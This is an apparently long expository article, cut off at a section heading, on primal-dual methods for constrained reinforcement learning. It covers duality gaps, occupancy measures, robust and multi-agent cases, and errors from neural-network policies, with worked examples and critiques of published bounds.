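# Primal-dual constrained reinforcement learning: zero duality gap, averaged policies and the final policy that is deployed

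## Constrained decision problems and what it means for training to converge

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a cost, and limits how much of it the policy may incur on average. For example, a delivery robot should be fast but keep its collisions below a limit. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that should send as much data as it can while keeping enough users connected. Primal-dual methods, a widely used family of algorithms for such problems, penalize the cost and adjust the weight of the penalty during training. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below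 it. These methods have convergence proofs, but "converge" has several meanings in those proofs, and only one of them concerns the policy that exists when training stops.

### The problem and its Lagrangian

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. At each step the system is in some state s and the policy π picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Two totals describe how a policy performs:

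R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later steps less weight. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, neither total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The task is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b, where b is the cost limit. R* is the highest R(π) of any policy that meets this limit.

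Much of the literature instead writes the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. Defining cost as one minus utility, and b as 1/(1 − γ) minus their threshold, makes their problem equivalent to this one.

A simpler approach would be to pick a penalty weight by hand and train on reward minus weighted cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, object that no straightforward relation links the weight to the cost that the trained policy ends up with, so that tuning the weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself. The Lagrangian keeps the weighted sum but turns the weight into a variable:

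L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b),  with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Once λ is fixed, the term λb is constant and does not affect which policy is best. The problem is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, and any existing algorithm for such problems can work on it.

The dual function d(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. For every λ ≥ 0, it is an upper bound on R*, the best feasible reward. This is because any policy that meets the limit has C(π) − b ≤ 0, so the term −λ(C(π) − b) is non-negative and L(π, λ) is at least R(π). The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and R*.

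### Two options and a limit of one half

A one-step problem illustrates this. Option A has reward 1 and cost 1, option B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 1/2. A policy is the probability p of choosing A, so the expected reward R and expected cost C both equal p. Reward increases with p and the limit requires p ≤ 1/2, so the best policy is p = 1/2 and R* = 1/2.

The Lagrangian is

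L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 1/2) = p(1 − λ) + λ/2

When λ is below 1, A adds more reward than penalty, so the maximizing policy is p = 1 and d(λ) = 1 − λ/2. When λ is above 1, the maximizing policy is p = 0 and d(λ) = λ/2. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where the dual function reaches its minimum of 1/2. This minimum equals R*, so the duality gap is zero.

At λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 1/2 for every p. The policy p = 1/2 maximizes it, but so do p = 1, whose cost is twice the limit, and p = 0, which earns no reward. No other λ selects p = 1/2, because the maximizing policy always chooses A when λ is below 1 and always chooses B when λ is above 1. The optimal multiplier therefore gives the optimal value but does not determine the optimal policy.

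The zero gap also depends on which policies are allowed, because restricting them can leave the dual bound unchanged while excluding every policy that achieves it. Suppose the policy must be deterministic, so only p = 0 and p = 1 remain. One of these two policies attains the maximum at every λ, so the dual function is unchanged and its minimum is still 1/2. But the only policy that meets the limit is now B, with a reward of 0, so the gap is 1/2.

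Randomization also matters in problems with several states. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a case with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 and costs 1. Staying on the left earns and costs nothing, while an episode that begins on the right earns 1 and receives a cost credit of 1. The average cost must not exceed zero. If three quarters of episodes begin on the left, the best policy moves right with probability 1/3 and earns 1/2 on average, against 1/4 for the best deterministic policy within the limit. If only 60 percent begin there, the best probability is 2/3. Unlike an unconstrained MDP, a constrained one may have no policy that is best from every starting state, so a policy that is optimal for the starting states of training can exceed the cost limit or be too cautious for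 a different mix.

### Slater's condition

Most of the theory assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy π̄ to satisfy the constraint with a margin, so that C(π̄) ≤ b − ξ for some ξ > 0. For ordinary convex problems, this condition guarantees that the duality gap is zero and that an optimal multiplier exists, a standard result that *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates. Constrained MDPs are not convex in that sense. Ding and colleagues construct a small one in which the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the parameters that satisfy the constraint do not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for bounded rewards and under Slater's condition, the gap is zero when the maximization runs over all stochastic policies. Their proof uses the occupancy measure,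 which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair.

Slater's condition also keeps the price finite. When the gap is zero, the dual function at an optimal multiplier λ* equals R*, and it is at least as large as the Lagrangian of the cautious policy π̄. Hence R* ≥ R(π̄) + λ*ξ, which rearranges to

λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄)) / ξ

In the two-option problem, B can serve as π̄, with ξ = 1/2 and a reward of 0. The bound is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, which equals the optimal multiplier. If the limit is lowered from 1/2 to 0, only p = 0 is feasible, there is no slack, and every multiplier of 1 or more is optimal. An algorithm that raises the multiplier after each violation would never lower it, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

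### The basic loop

The multiplier is unknown at the start, because it depends on the environment. Primal-dual training finds it by feedback:

1. Run the current policy π and estimate its reward and its cost.
2. Change π so as to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b)), where η > 0 is a step size.

If the policy's cost C(π) exceeds b, the multiplier λ increases in proportion to the excess. If the cost is below b, λ decreases, though never below zero. In the two-option problem, a policy that always picks A raises λ by η/2, and one that always picks B lowers it by the same amount. This update is a gradient descent step on the Lagrangian, whose derivative with respect to λ is −(C(π) − b). The policy is trained to increase the same function, so the pair behaves like two players in a zero-sum game. The target is a saddle point, a policy and a multiplier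 such that neither player gains by changing alone.

Algorithms differ in how much work they put into the second step. Dual descent finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before updating λ, so each update requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. A primal-dual method in the narrower sense takes only one or a few policy steps between updates of λ. This takes far less computation and is closer to what practitioners run, but λ keeps changing before the policy has adapted to it. Each successive policy, or policy and λ together, is called an iterate.

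### Value, average and final policy

When a paper reports that such a loop converges to the optimum, the claim could be about the optimal value. In that case the multiplier approaches a λ* that minimizes the dual function, and if the duality gap is zero, the procedure has found R*. In the two-option problem, it has found the best feasible reward, 1/2, and the multiplier, 1, but not the policy p = 1/2, because every p gives the same Lagrangian value at that multiplier. In practice, this means that one cannot stop the multiplier updates at some step and claim that the current policy is close to optimal, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for a version of the problem with long-run averages instead of discounting.

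A different claim concerns the average over training. After T steps with policies π₀ to π_{T−1}, it takes the form

(1/T) Σ R(πₜ) ≥ R* − ε  and  (1/T) Σ C(πₜ) ≤ b + ε

for a small error ε. The 2022 theorem of Ding and colleagues is of this type, with both errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√T when a table holds a separate parameter for every state and action. It is a real guarantee about the policies of training taken together, and a mixture policy, which draws one stored iterate at random and follows it for a whole episode, has exactly these averages as its expected reward and cost. But the averages allow cancellation. Let training alternate between p = 1 and p = 0 in the two-option problem. Average reward is 1/2 and average cost is 1/2, so ε is zero after any even number of steps, while every single policy along the way either costs double the limit or earns nothing. Counting only the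 positive violations, which gives the strong violation, exposes the difference: the excess is 1/2 on every other step, or 1/4 per step on average, and it never shrinks.

This kind of swing also occurs in actual runs. Lu and colleagues trained on nearly the same problem, with a limit of 0.3 instead of 1/2, so the best policy picks A with probability 0.3. They ran the primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues for 1,000 steps, and its policies oscillated around the optimum without settling. The step sizes match those in the 2022 theorem for a one-step problem, but the theorem does not rule out this oscillation.

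The remaining claim is about the last iterate, the final policy π_T itself:

R(π_T) ≥ R* − ε  and  C(π_T) ≤ b + ε

In the example this means that p is close to 1/2 when training ends. If the final policies keep improving as T grows, the averages must eventually become good as well, because early mistakes carry less and less weight. The alternating sequence shows that good averages do not guarantee good final policies. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticize average and mixture guarantees for concealing oscillation and overshoot in the individual policies. They also hold that a final-policy guarantee without a rate is of little use, since a method that converges only in the limit may oscillate and overshoot for any finite length of time.

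Even with a known convergence rate, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to ε, so the policy may still violate the constraint. The usual fix is to train against a stricter limit. If ε is 0.05, the two-option policy could aim for a cost of 0.45 and be sure to end at 0.5 or below, but its reward could be up to 0.1 lower.

### Expected cost and the single episode

All three claims concern C(π), which is an expectation. The optimal policy p = 1/2 has an expected cost of exactly 1/2, but half of its episodes cost 0 and the other half cost 1, twice the limit. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a policy that meets the limit b can have at most half of its episodes cost 2b or more, and at most a tenth cost 10b or more. The two-option policy reaches the first of these bounds exactly. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for energy use or average delay, but not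 for collisions with people. Researchers have separate formulations for such cases, including chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad event, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at every step. Discounting further weakens the link between C(π) and the costs incurred in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a cost that arises at step 100 enters C(π) at about 37 percent of its size.

A final-policy guarantee is weaker than it may sound to an engineer, but it is still the strongest of the three claims and the one that matches practice. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a robot in the field runs one learned policy, not an average of the policies from training. That policy is usually a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are combinations of states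 and actions, so it cannot represent every policy over which the dual function takes its maximum. It therefore matters which of the three claims a convergence theorem proves, and whether that claim still holds for the deployed network.

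## How constrained reinforcement learning was shown to have no duality gap, 1988 to 2019

Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap when the policy may be any stochastic rule. Even then, the result is not obvious, because standard duality theory covers maximizing a concave function over a convex set, and a policy's expected reward is not a concave function of its action probabilities.

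### Why a gap was to be expected

A problem with two states shows how concavity can fail. It comes from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to study uncertain transitions. A system starts in state s₀, where every step earns a reward of 1. One action, "stay", keeps it there. The other, "leave", moves it to state s₁ with probability q and otherwise has no effect. A step in s₁ earns nothing and returns the system to s₀. The system must spend a minimum discounted time in s₁. This constraint can be written by giving each step in s₀ a cost of 1 and requiring that C(π) not exceed b.

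A policy is the probability x of choosing "leave" in s₀. For γ = 1/2, the formula that Ma and colleagues derive for the expected reward reduces to

R(x) = 4 / (2 + qx)

Suppose q = 1/2. Then R is 2 at x = 0 and 1.6 at x = 1, which average to 1.8. A concave function would be at least 1.8 at x = 1/2, but R is only about 1.78 there. R is not concave because x only has an effect while the system is in s₀, and the system is there less often when x is larger.

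Plotting every policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, shows how this could affect the duality gap. For a given multiplier λ, maximizing the Lagrangian means lowering a line of slope λ from above until it touches one of the points. Together, these lines trace the outer edge of the set of points, which passes straight over any dent. When the cost limit binds, the dual bound is the height of this edge at C = b, and the duality gap is the depth of any dent there. A nonconcave reward could easily produce such a dent.

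In the two-state problem it does not. Reward and cost are equal for every policy, since both count the discounted time in s₀, so all the points lie on a straight line even though the reward is not concave in x. The proofs of zero duality gap show that this lack of concavity creates no gap in any constrained MDP, whatever its rewards and costs. They describe a policy by where it spends its time instead of by its action probabilities.

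### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over all time steps t and P is the probability under π. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Reward and cost become weighted sums of these shares:

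R(π) = Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ)  and  C(π) = Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Both are linear in ρ. The difficulty has moved to the question of which tables of numbers ρ are the occupancy measure of some policy. For finitely many states and actions, they are exactly the non-negative tables that satisfy one balance equation for every state s′:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

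Here μ is the distribution of the starting state, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, and the last sum runs over all states and actions. The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is the time from starting there plus the time from transitions into it. These equations are linear too, so the constrained problem is a linear program: maximize the reward sum over non-negative ρ, subject to the balance equations and the cost limit.

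A policy can be read off from any solution. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out the formula:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

The recovered policy π chooses action a in state s with probability equal to the share of the time in s that ρ assigns to a. In a state where ρ assigns no time, π can choose any action. The occupancy measure of π is ρ, because for γ < 1 the balance equations with π fixed have only one solution for the time spent in each state.

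In the two-state problem with q = 1/2 and γ = 1/2, let v be the share of time spent choosing "leave" in s₀. By the balance equation for s₁, the share of time spent in s₁ is v/4. The reward is 2 − v/2, which is linear in v. With a cost limit of b = 1.9, v must be at least 0.2. The best choice is v = 0.2, with 0.75 of the time going to "stay" and 0.05 to s₁. The recovered policy leaves with probability 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and its reward is 1.9.

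The linear program for finite problems without a cost limit is older than this literature. In *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, Borkar credits it to Manne and points out that it can handle limits on secondary costs, which are awkward for dynamic programming. Borkar's earlier paper, *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (1988), had extended the idea to countably many states and compact sets of actions. Its central lemma states that for every strategy, even one that uses the entire history of states and actions, there is a stationary randomized policy, which depends only on the current state, with the same discounted occupancy measure. Borkar also proved that the set of all these measures is compact and convex, meaning that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure.

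The lemma makes convexity easy to understand. A mixture policy that draws π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise has the occupancy measure wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂. It needs memory, because it must remember the draw, but the lemma guarantees a stationary policy that spends its time in the same way. The recovery formula gives that policy as

π(a | s) = [wρ₁(s)π₁(a | s) + (1 − w)ρ₂(s)π₂(a | s)] / [wρ₁(s) + (1 − w)ρ₂(s)]

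with ρᵢ(s) for the total time that πᵢ spends in state s. Each policy's action probabilities count in proportion to how often it visits the state. In the two-state problem, an even mixture of "always stay" and "always leave" has reward 1.8. The stationary policy that matches it leaves with probability 4/9, not 1/2, because "always leave" spends less time in s₀. Averaging the action probabilities directly gave the shortfall in the plain calculation above.

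The zero gap follows from convexity. The Lagrangian is linear in ρ for fixed λ and linear in λ for fixed ρ, and both variables range over convex sets. A minimax theorem then allows the maximum over ρ and the minimum over λ to be swapped without changing the value, so the duality gap is zero. Chen and colleagues give this argument for the finite case and attribute the minimax theorem to Altman's work on constrained MDPs. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) had found no duality gap between the linear program and its dual under suitable conditions. That result covers countably many states and total expected cost, with discounted cost as a special case. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) reduces the finite problem to a linear program, derives the dual program by a Lagrangian argument, and then extends the results to infinite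 state and action spaces. In *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) later showed, for total expected cost over an infinite horizon and under technical conditions, that the linear program has the same optimal value as the control problem and that its solution yields an optimal randomized stationary policy.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

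The linear program also explains why constrained problems need random policies while ordinary MDPs do not. A linear function over a compact convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, a point that is not the average of two other points in the set. Borkar proved that every extreme point of the set of occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Without a cost limit, some deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

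A cost limit cuts the set with a plane, creating new corners that lie between deterministic policies on opposite sides of the plane. In the two-state problem, "always stay" has cost 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.9, and "always leave" has cost 1.6 and reward 1.6. The optimal policy lies between them and is not deterministic.

In a finite problem with one cost limit, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. This follows from counting the positive entries at a corner of the linear program. There are at most as many as there are constraints, excluding the sign conditions, which with one cost limit is one more than the number of states. Each state the policy visits needs at least one action with a positive share, so at most one entry is left for a second action. Each further cost limit can add one more random choice.

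In continuous state spaces, even this randomization can be unnecessary. If the initial distribution and the transitions both assign zero probability to every individual state, a deterministic policy can take one action in part of a small region and another action in the rest, which has the effect of choosing between them at random.

A linear program is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because it has one variable for every state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities, which a learning system does not know. The theory is still useful for learning because it justifies working with multipliers. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint and is always convex, and when there is no duality gap, its optimal value equals that of the original constrained problem.

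### Theorem 1 of 2019

Paternain and colleagues stated this justification directly for reinforcement learning. In their setting, states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and motor torques, lie in compact subsets of Euclidean space, and transitions have a probability density. They show in Theorem 1 that the duality gap over all stochastic policies is zero if the reward and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

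The proof studies how the best reward changes when the limit moves. With a single constraint, the perturbation function is

P(δ) = the largest R(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ b − δ

A positive δ tightens the limit and a negative δ loosens it. P(0) is R*. If no policy can meet the tightened limit, P(δ) is minus infinity. There is no duality gap if Slater's condition holds and P is concave. Paternain and colleagues use this known result from convex analysis, which they name after Fenchel and Moreau.

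The reason is geometric. A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at δ = 0. Because tightening the limit can never increase the best reward, this line does not slope upward. Call its slope −λ*, so that λ* ≥ 0 and

P(δ) ≤ R* − λ*δ  for every δ

Slater's condition ensures that P is still finite for a slightly tighter limit, which prevents the line from being vertical. Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and set δ = b − C(π). The policy meets the limit b − δ exactly, so R(π) ≤ P(δ) ≤ R* − λ*(b − C(π)). Moving the last term to the left gives

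R(π) − λ*(C(π) − b) ≤ R*

The left side is the Lagrangian at λ*. Since no policy makes it larger than R*, the dual function at λ* is at most R*. The dual function is also at least R* for every multiplier, so at λ* it equals R*. In this argument, λ* is the rate at which the best reward falls as the limit becomes tighter.

It remains to prove that P is concave, and this is where occupancy measures come in. The steps are:

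1. Choose two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ and a weight w between 0 and 1. If one of the two limits is impossible to meet, the inequality for concavity holds trivially. Otherwise let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for the two limits.
2. Write their rewards and costs as integrals over the occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. Boundedness permits the exchange of the infinite sum over time and the integral.
3. Form the average wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy π_w has this average as its own measure.
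4. By linearity, the reward of π_w is wP(δ₁) + (1 − w)P(δ₂), and its cost is at most b − (wδ₁ + (1 − w)δ₂).
5. The policy π_w is therefore a candidate for the perturbation wδ₁ + (1 − w)δ₂, and the best reward there is at least wP(δ₁) + (1 − w)P(δ₂). This is the definition of concavity.

With several constraints, δ becomes a vector and nothing else changes.

The two-option problem from the previous section has no duality gap with random policies but has one with deterministic policies. Option A had reward and cost 1, option B had reward and cost 0, and the limit was 1/2. With random policies, P(δ) = 1/2 − δ for δ between −1/2 and 1/2, a straight line whose slope gives λ* = 1. With deterministic policies, P is 1 when the limit is loosened by 1/2 or more, and 0 for any tighter limit that B can still meet. The lowest concave function above this P equals 1/2 at δ = 0, where P itself is 0, so the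 gap is 1/2. Step 3 fails for deterministic policies because the average of two such policies' occupancy measures need not be the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

The conclusion of Theorem 1 was only partly new. For finite problems, a zero gap follows from linear programming duality, without requiring Slater's condition. In the two-option problem with a limit of 0, for example, no policy has slack and the gap is still zero. Altman had results for countable and more general infinite spaces. Paternain and colleagues also took the fact on which step 3 depends, that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact, from earlier work. They added a short proof in the continuous setting that deep reinforcement learning uses, and built on it with an extension to policies that a neural network can approximate and a convergence argument for primal-dual training.

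They also acknowledged practical limits of the theorem. Evaluating the dual function at a single λ requires finding the best of all stochastic policies for the reward r − λc, which is intractable in general. Theorem 1 shows that two optimal values are equal, but this does not by itself give an optimal policy.

### Uncertain transitions

The proof holds only if the environment has one fixed set of transition probabilities. Engineers often do not trust their estimates of these probabilities, for instance when they train a robot in simulation and its parts will age in use. Robust constrained reinforcement learning therefore specifies a range of possible transition probabilities and evaluates each policy's reward and cost separately, each under the probabilities in that range that are worst for it. Ma and colleagues showed that this can create a duality gap, and they describe their example as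 the first theoretical one of its kind.

Their example is the two-state problem with q, the probability that "leave" succeeds, anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the reward is q = 0.75, because the system then leaves the rewarding state quickly. The worst case for the cost is q = 0.25, because the system then lingers in the costly state, which is the same state. With γ = 1/2, the worst-case values are

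R(x) = 4 / (2 + 0.75x)  and  C(x) = 4 / (2 + 0.25x)

Reward and cost no longer curve in the same way as x changes. The limit is again b = 1.9, which requires 0.1 units of discounted time in s₁. The cost meets the limit when x is at least 8/19, about 0.42. The reward falls as x rises, so x = 8/19 is the best choice and gives R* = 19/11, about 1.727.

For the dual bound, Ma and colleagues show that the Lagrangian is always largest at one of the two extremes, x = 0 or x = 1. Its values there are

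L(0, λ) = 2 − 0.1λ  and  L(1, λ) = 16/11 + (11/90)λ

One falls as λ increases and the other rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11. The dual bound is 193/110, about 1.755, and the duality gap is 3/110, about 0.027.

The gap is small, and it shrinks as the uncertainty about q shrinks. If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is about 0.008. If q is known to be 1/2, the best feasible reward and the dual bound are both 1.9, so the gap is zero, in agreement with Theorem 1.

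Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a version that requires a full unit of discounted time in s₁. This is not a valid duality gap, because no policy satisfies that constraint. Even a policy that always tries to leave spends only 2/9 of a unit there in the worst case. Their general formulas do give a positive gap for requirements that a policy can meet, such as 0.1, so their claim that gaps exist still holds.

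Recovering a policy from an average of occupancy measures fails here. A mixture that always stays in 55 percent of episodes and always tries to leave in the other 45 percent has a worst-case cost of exactly 1.9 and a worst-case reward of 193/110, which is the dual bound. With known transitions, a stationary policy could do the same. But the recovery formula weights the two policies by their time in s₀, which depends on q. The matching policy tries to leave with probability 0.37 if q is 0.75 and 0.42 if q is 0.25, so no single stationary policy matches the mixture in both cases.

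This also explains the apparently contradictory 2024 proof by Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues that robust constrained problems do have strong duality. As Ma and colleagues point out, that proof uses a different set of policies, in which the system draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it. This may be acceptable for a robot, but it is a different problem from finding one stochastic policy.

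Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that does not use multipliers. It improves a violated constraint whenever there is one and otherwise improves the reward. It also stores the best policy so far that met the limits within a tolerance. Its error after T steps is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty. They added the second term after a public review discussion revealed a mistake in their original proof. This term does not vanish with longer training, so avoiding the dual problem does not guarantee an exact solution either. They also note that a positive duality gap does not by itself prove that a primal-dual algorithm must fail.

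### Agents that choose independently

Duality can fail with known transitions too, if several agents must act without a shared source of randomness. In constrained cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent sees the state and draws its action independently, so the joint policy is a product of the individual policies. Chen and colleagues proved that such problems can have a strictly positive duality gap.

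Their example has two agents, one state, two actions called 0 and 1, and γ = 1/2. The team earns 1 per step if both agents choose the same action. There are two safety scores: the first is 1 when both choose 0, the second is 1 when both choose 1, and each must have a discounted total of at least 1/8. (In terms of costs, set each cost to one minus the score and each limit to 15/8.) If p and q are now the probabilities with which the two agents choose 0, the problem is to maximize

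2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)  subject to  2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8

The agents have to use both matching pairs some of the time, but because they randomize separately, their actions sometimes don't match. Their highest total reward is 5/4, at p = q = 1/4 or p = q = 3/4. If they could both see the same coin flips, they could always match and earn 2, the highest possible value, while still meeting both safety requirements. The dual bound is also 2, so the duality gap is 3/4.

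For fixed multipliers, the team faces an ordinary problem without constraints, and some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Agents can follow that policy without coordinating at run time, so independent and coordinated agents have the same dual function. Coordinated agents have no duality gap by the single-agent theory, so the dual bound equals the value achievable with a shared coin. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent agents have a positive gap exactly when every optimal coordinated policy requires correlated actions.

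In terms of occupancy measures, independence adds quadratic equations to the linear program. For the two agents above, the shares must satisfy ρ(0,0)·ρ(1,1) = ρ(0,1)·ρ(1,0). "Both always choose 0" and "both always choose 1" satisfy this equation, but their average does not, because its left side is 1/4 and its right side is 0. The set of allowed occupancy measures is therefore no longer convex, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for programs of this form. By contrast, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) establishes strong duality for cooperating agents that act on their histories of observations, using a minimax theorem that requires a convex and compact set of strategies.

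Chen and colleagues analyzed a form of dual descent for such teams. Averaged over training, its reward shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their bound on the strong violation, weighted by the largest multipliers allowed, shrinks at the same rate, but only down to twice the duality gap. In their example, however long the algorithm runs, it alternates between both agents choosing 0 and both choosing 1, and each of these policies breaks one of the two safety requirements. Drawing one of the stored policies at random for each episode would satisfy both requirements on average, but only if the agents share the draw, and the problem rules out that coordination.

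Chen and colleagues did better on this example with an algorithm that has no multipliers. Each agent improved a safety score if one was below its required level, and improved the reward otherwise. In simulation, the algorithm approached p = q = 1/4 and met both requirements after about 2,500 iterations. They then constructed a second example in which the ranking reverses, showing that independent choices can cause difficulty even without multipliers. Only the pair (0, 0) earns reward, either matching pair earns safety score, and the required score is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The multiplier method finds the optimum, in which both agents choose 0, in one iteration. If the other method starts with p + q = 1, it keeps that sum forever and never achieves a safety score above 1.

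In practical multi-agent systems, each agent's policy is usually further restricted to a parameterized formula or network. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) finds that the duality gap persists under this restriction, and that the approximation error of the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual agents' approximation errors.

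## What the 2019 theorem assumes about neural policies

Theorem 1 allows any stochastic policy, but a neural network with parameters θ can express only some of them. In the second half of their 2019 paper, Paternain and colleagues extend the theory to restricted classes of policies. They first bound how much value can be lost by using a parameterized policy, under a heading that includes the phrase "(almost) no price to pay". They then show that dual descent comes close to the restricted dual value.

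The promise depends on a condition called ε-universality. A class of policies π_θ is ε-universal if, for every policy π, there is some θ with

max over s of ∫ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| da ≤ ε

The integral is 0 when the two policies have the same action probabilities in state s, and 2 when they never choose the same action. If the policies differ only by a probability of q moved from one group of actions to another, the integral is 2q. With ε = 0.01, the network must therefore be able to approximate every possible policy with at most 0.005 of the probability misplaced in any state.

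### How small errors add up

A small error at each step could grow over a long episode, because a wrong action leads to states that π would not have visited. Lemma 1 of the paper limits this growth. Let Δₜ be the difference between the two policies' distributions over state-action pairs at step t, measured by the same kind of integral. The environment's transitions cannot increase the difference, and each new choice of action adds at most ε, so Δₜ is at most (t + 1)ε. Weighting step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ and adding up gives a bound on the occupancy measures:

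∫ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)| ds da ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right side is 1, which is half of the largest possible difference.

Theorem 2 converts this into a bound on value. Let d_θ(λ) be the dual function when the maximum runs only over policies in the class, and let D_θ be its lowest value. For one constraint, and with rewards and costs no larger than 1 in size, the theorem states that

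R* ≥ D_θ ≥ R* − (1 + λ_ε) ε / (1 − γ)

R* is still the best feasible reward over all policies, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier when the limit b is tightened by ε/(1 − γ). The first inequality holds because maximizing over fewer policies cannot raise the dual function. For the second, Paternain and colleagues use the fact that the Lagrangian sums r − λc, which is at most 1 + λ in size, and multiply this bound by the difference in occupancy measures. The multiplier appears because the Lagrangian multiplies any error in cost by λ.

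### A missing factor of 1/(1 − γ)

The proof of the second inequality contains a mistake. The occupancy measure adds up to 1, while R and C are totals that can reach 1/(1 − γ). Converting from one to the other requires a division by 1 − γ. Paternain and colleagues include this division when they write out the linear program for Theorem 1, but they leave it out in the appendix, where they prove Theorem 2. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, repeat both the correct conversion and the omission. With the factor restored, the bound is

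D_θ ≥ R* − (1 + λ_ε) ε / (1 − γ)²

and the limit in the definition of λ_ε must also be tightened by ε/(1 − γ)².

The difference is large for ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, a multiplier of 5 and ε = 0.01, the published formula gives a loss of at most 6 × 0.01/0.01 = 6, which would be tolerable when total reward can reach 100. The corrected formula gives 600, which is more than any policy can earn, so the bound is vacuous. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, a sharper calculation halves this to 300, which is still more than any policy can earn. The multiplier of 5 is also too optimistic. The corrected tightening is 100, the full range of C, so for any limit below 100, no policy can meet the tightened limit and λ_ε is infinite.

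The published formula is correct if reward and cost are measured as averages per step, but the bound is still uninformative because it allows a loss of 6 in a quantity that can be at most 1. With a multiplier of 5, ε would have to be about 0.000017 for the corrected bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of the maximum.

A simple example shows that the bound needs the extra factor. A robot on a ledge earns 1 per step until it steps off, and nothing afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.99. No policy can break its cost limit, so the multiplier is 0. Suppose its network can represent exactly the policies that step off with a probability of at least 0.5% at each step. This class is ε-universal with ε = 0.01. The best unrestricted policy never steps off and earns 100. The best policy in the class earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67, and D_θ is also about 67. According to the published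 formula, D_θ should be at least 99.

In a review published by NeurIPS, one referee called the claim that parameterization loses almost nothing an exaggeration, partly because ε/(1 − γ) can be large when γ is close to 1. The referee found no mistakes in the derivations, but the correct power of 1 − γ is 2, which makes the term a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

### The gap that a restricted class creates

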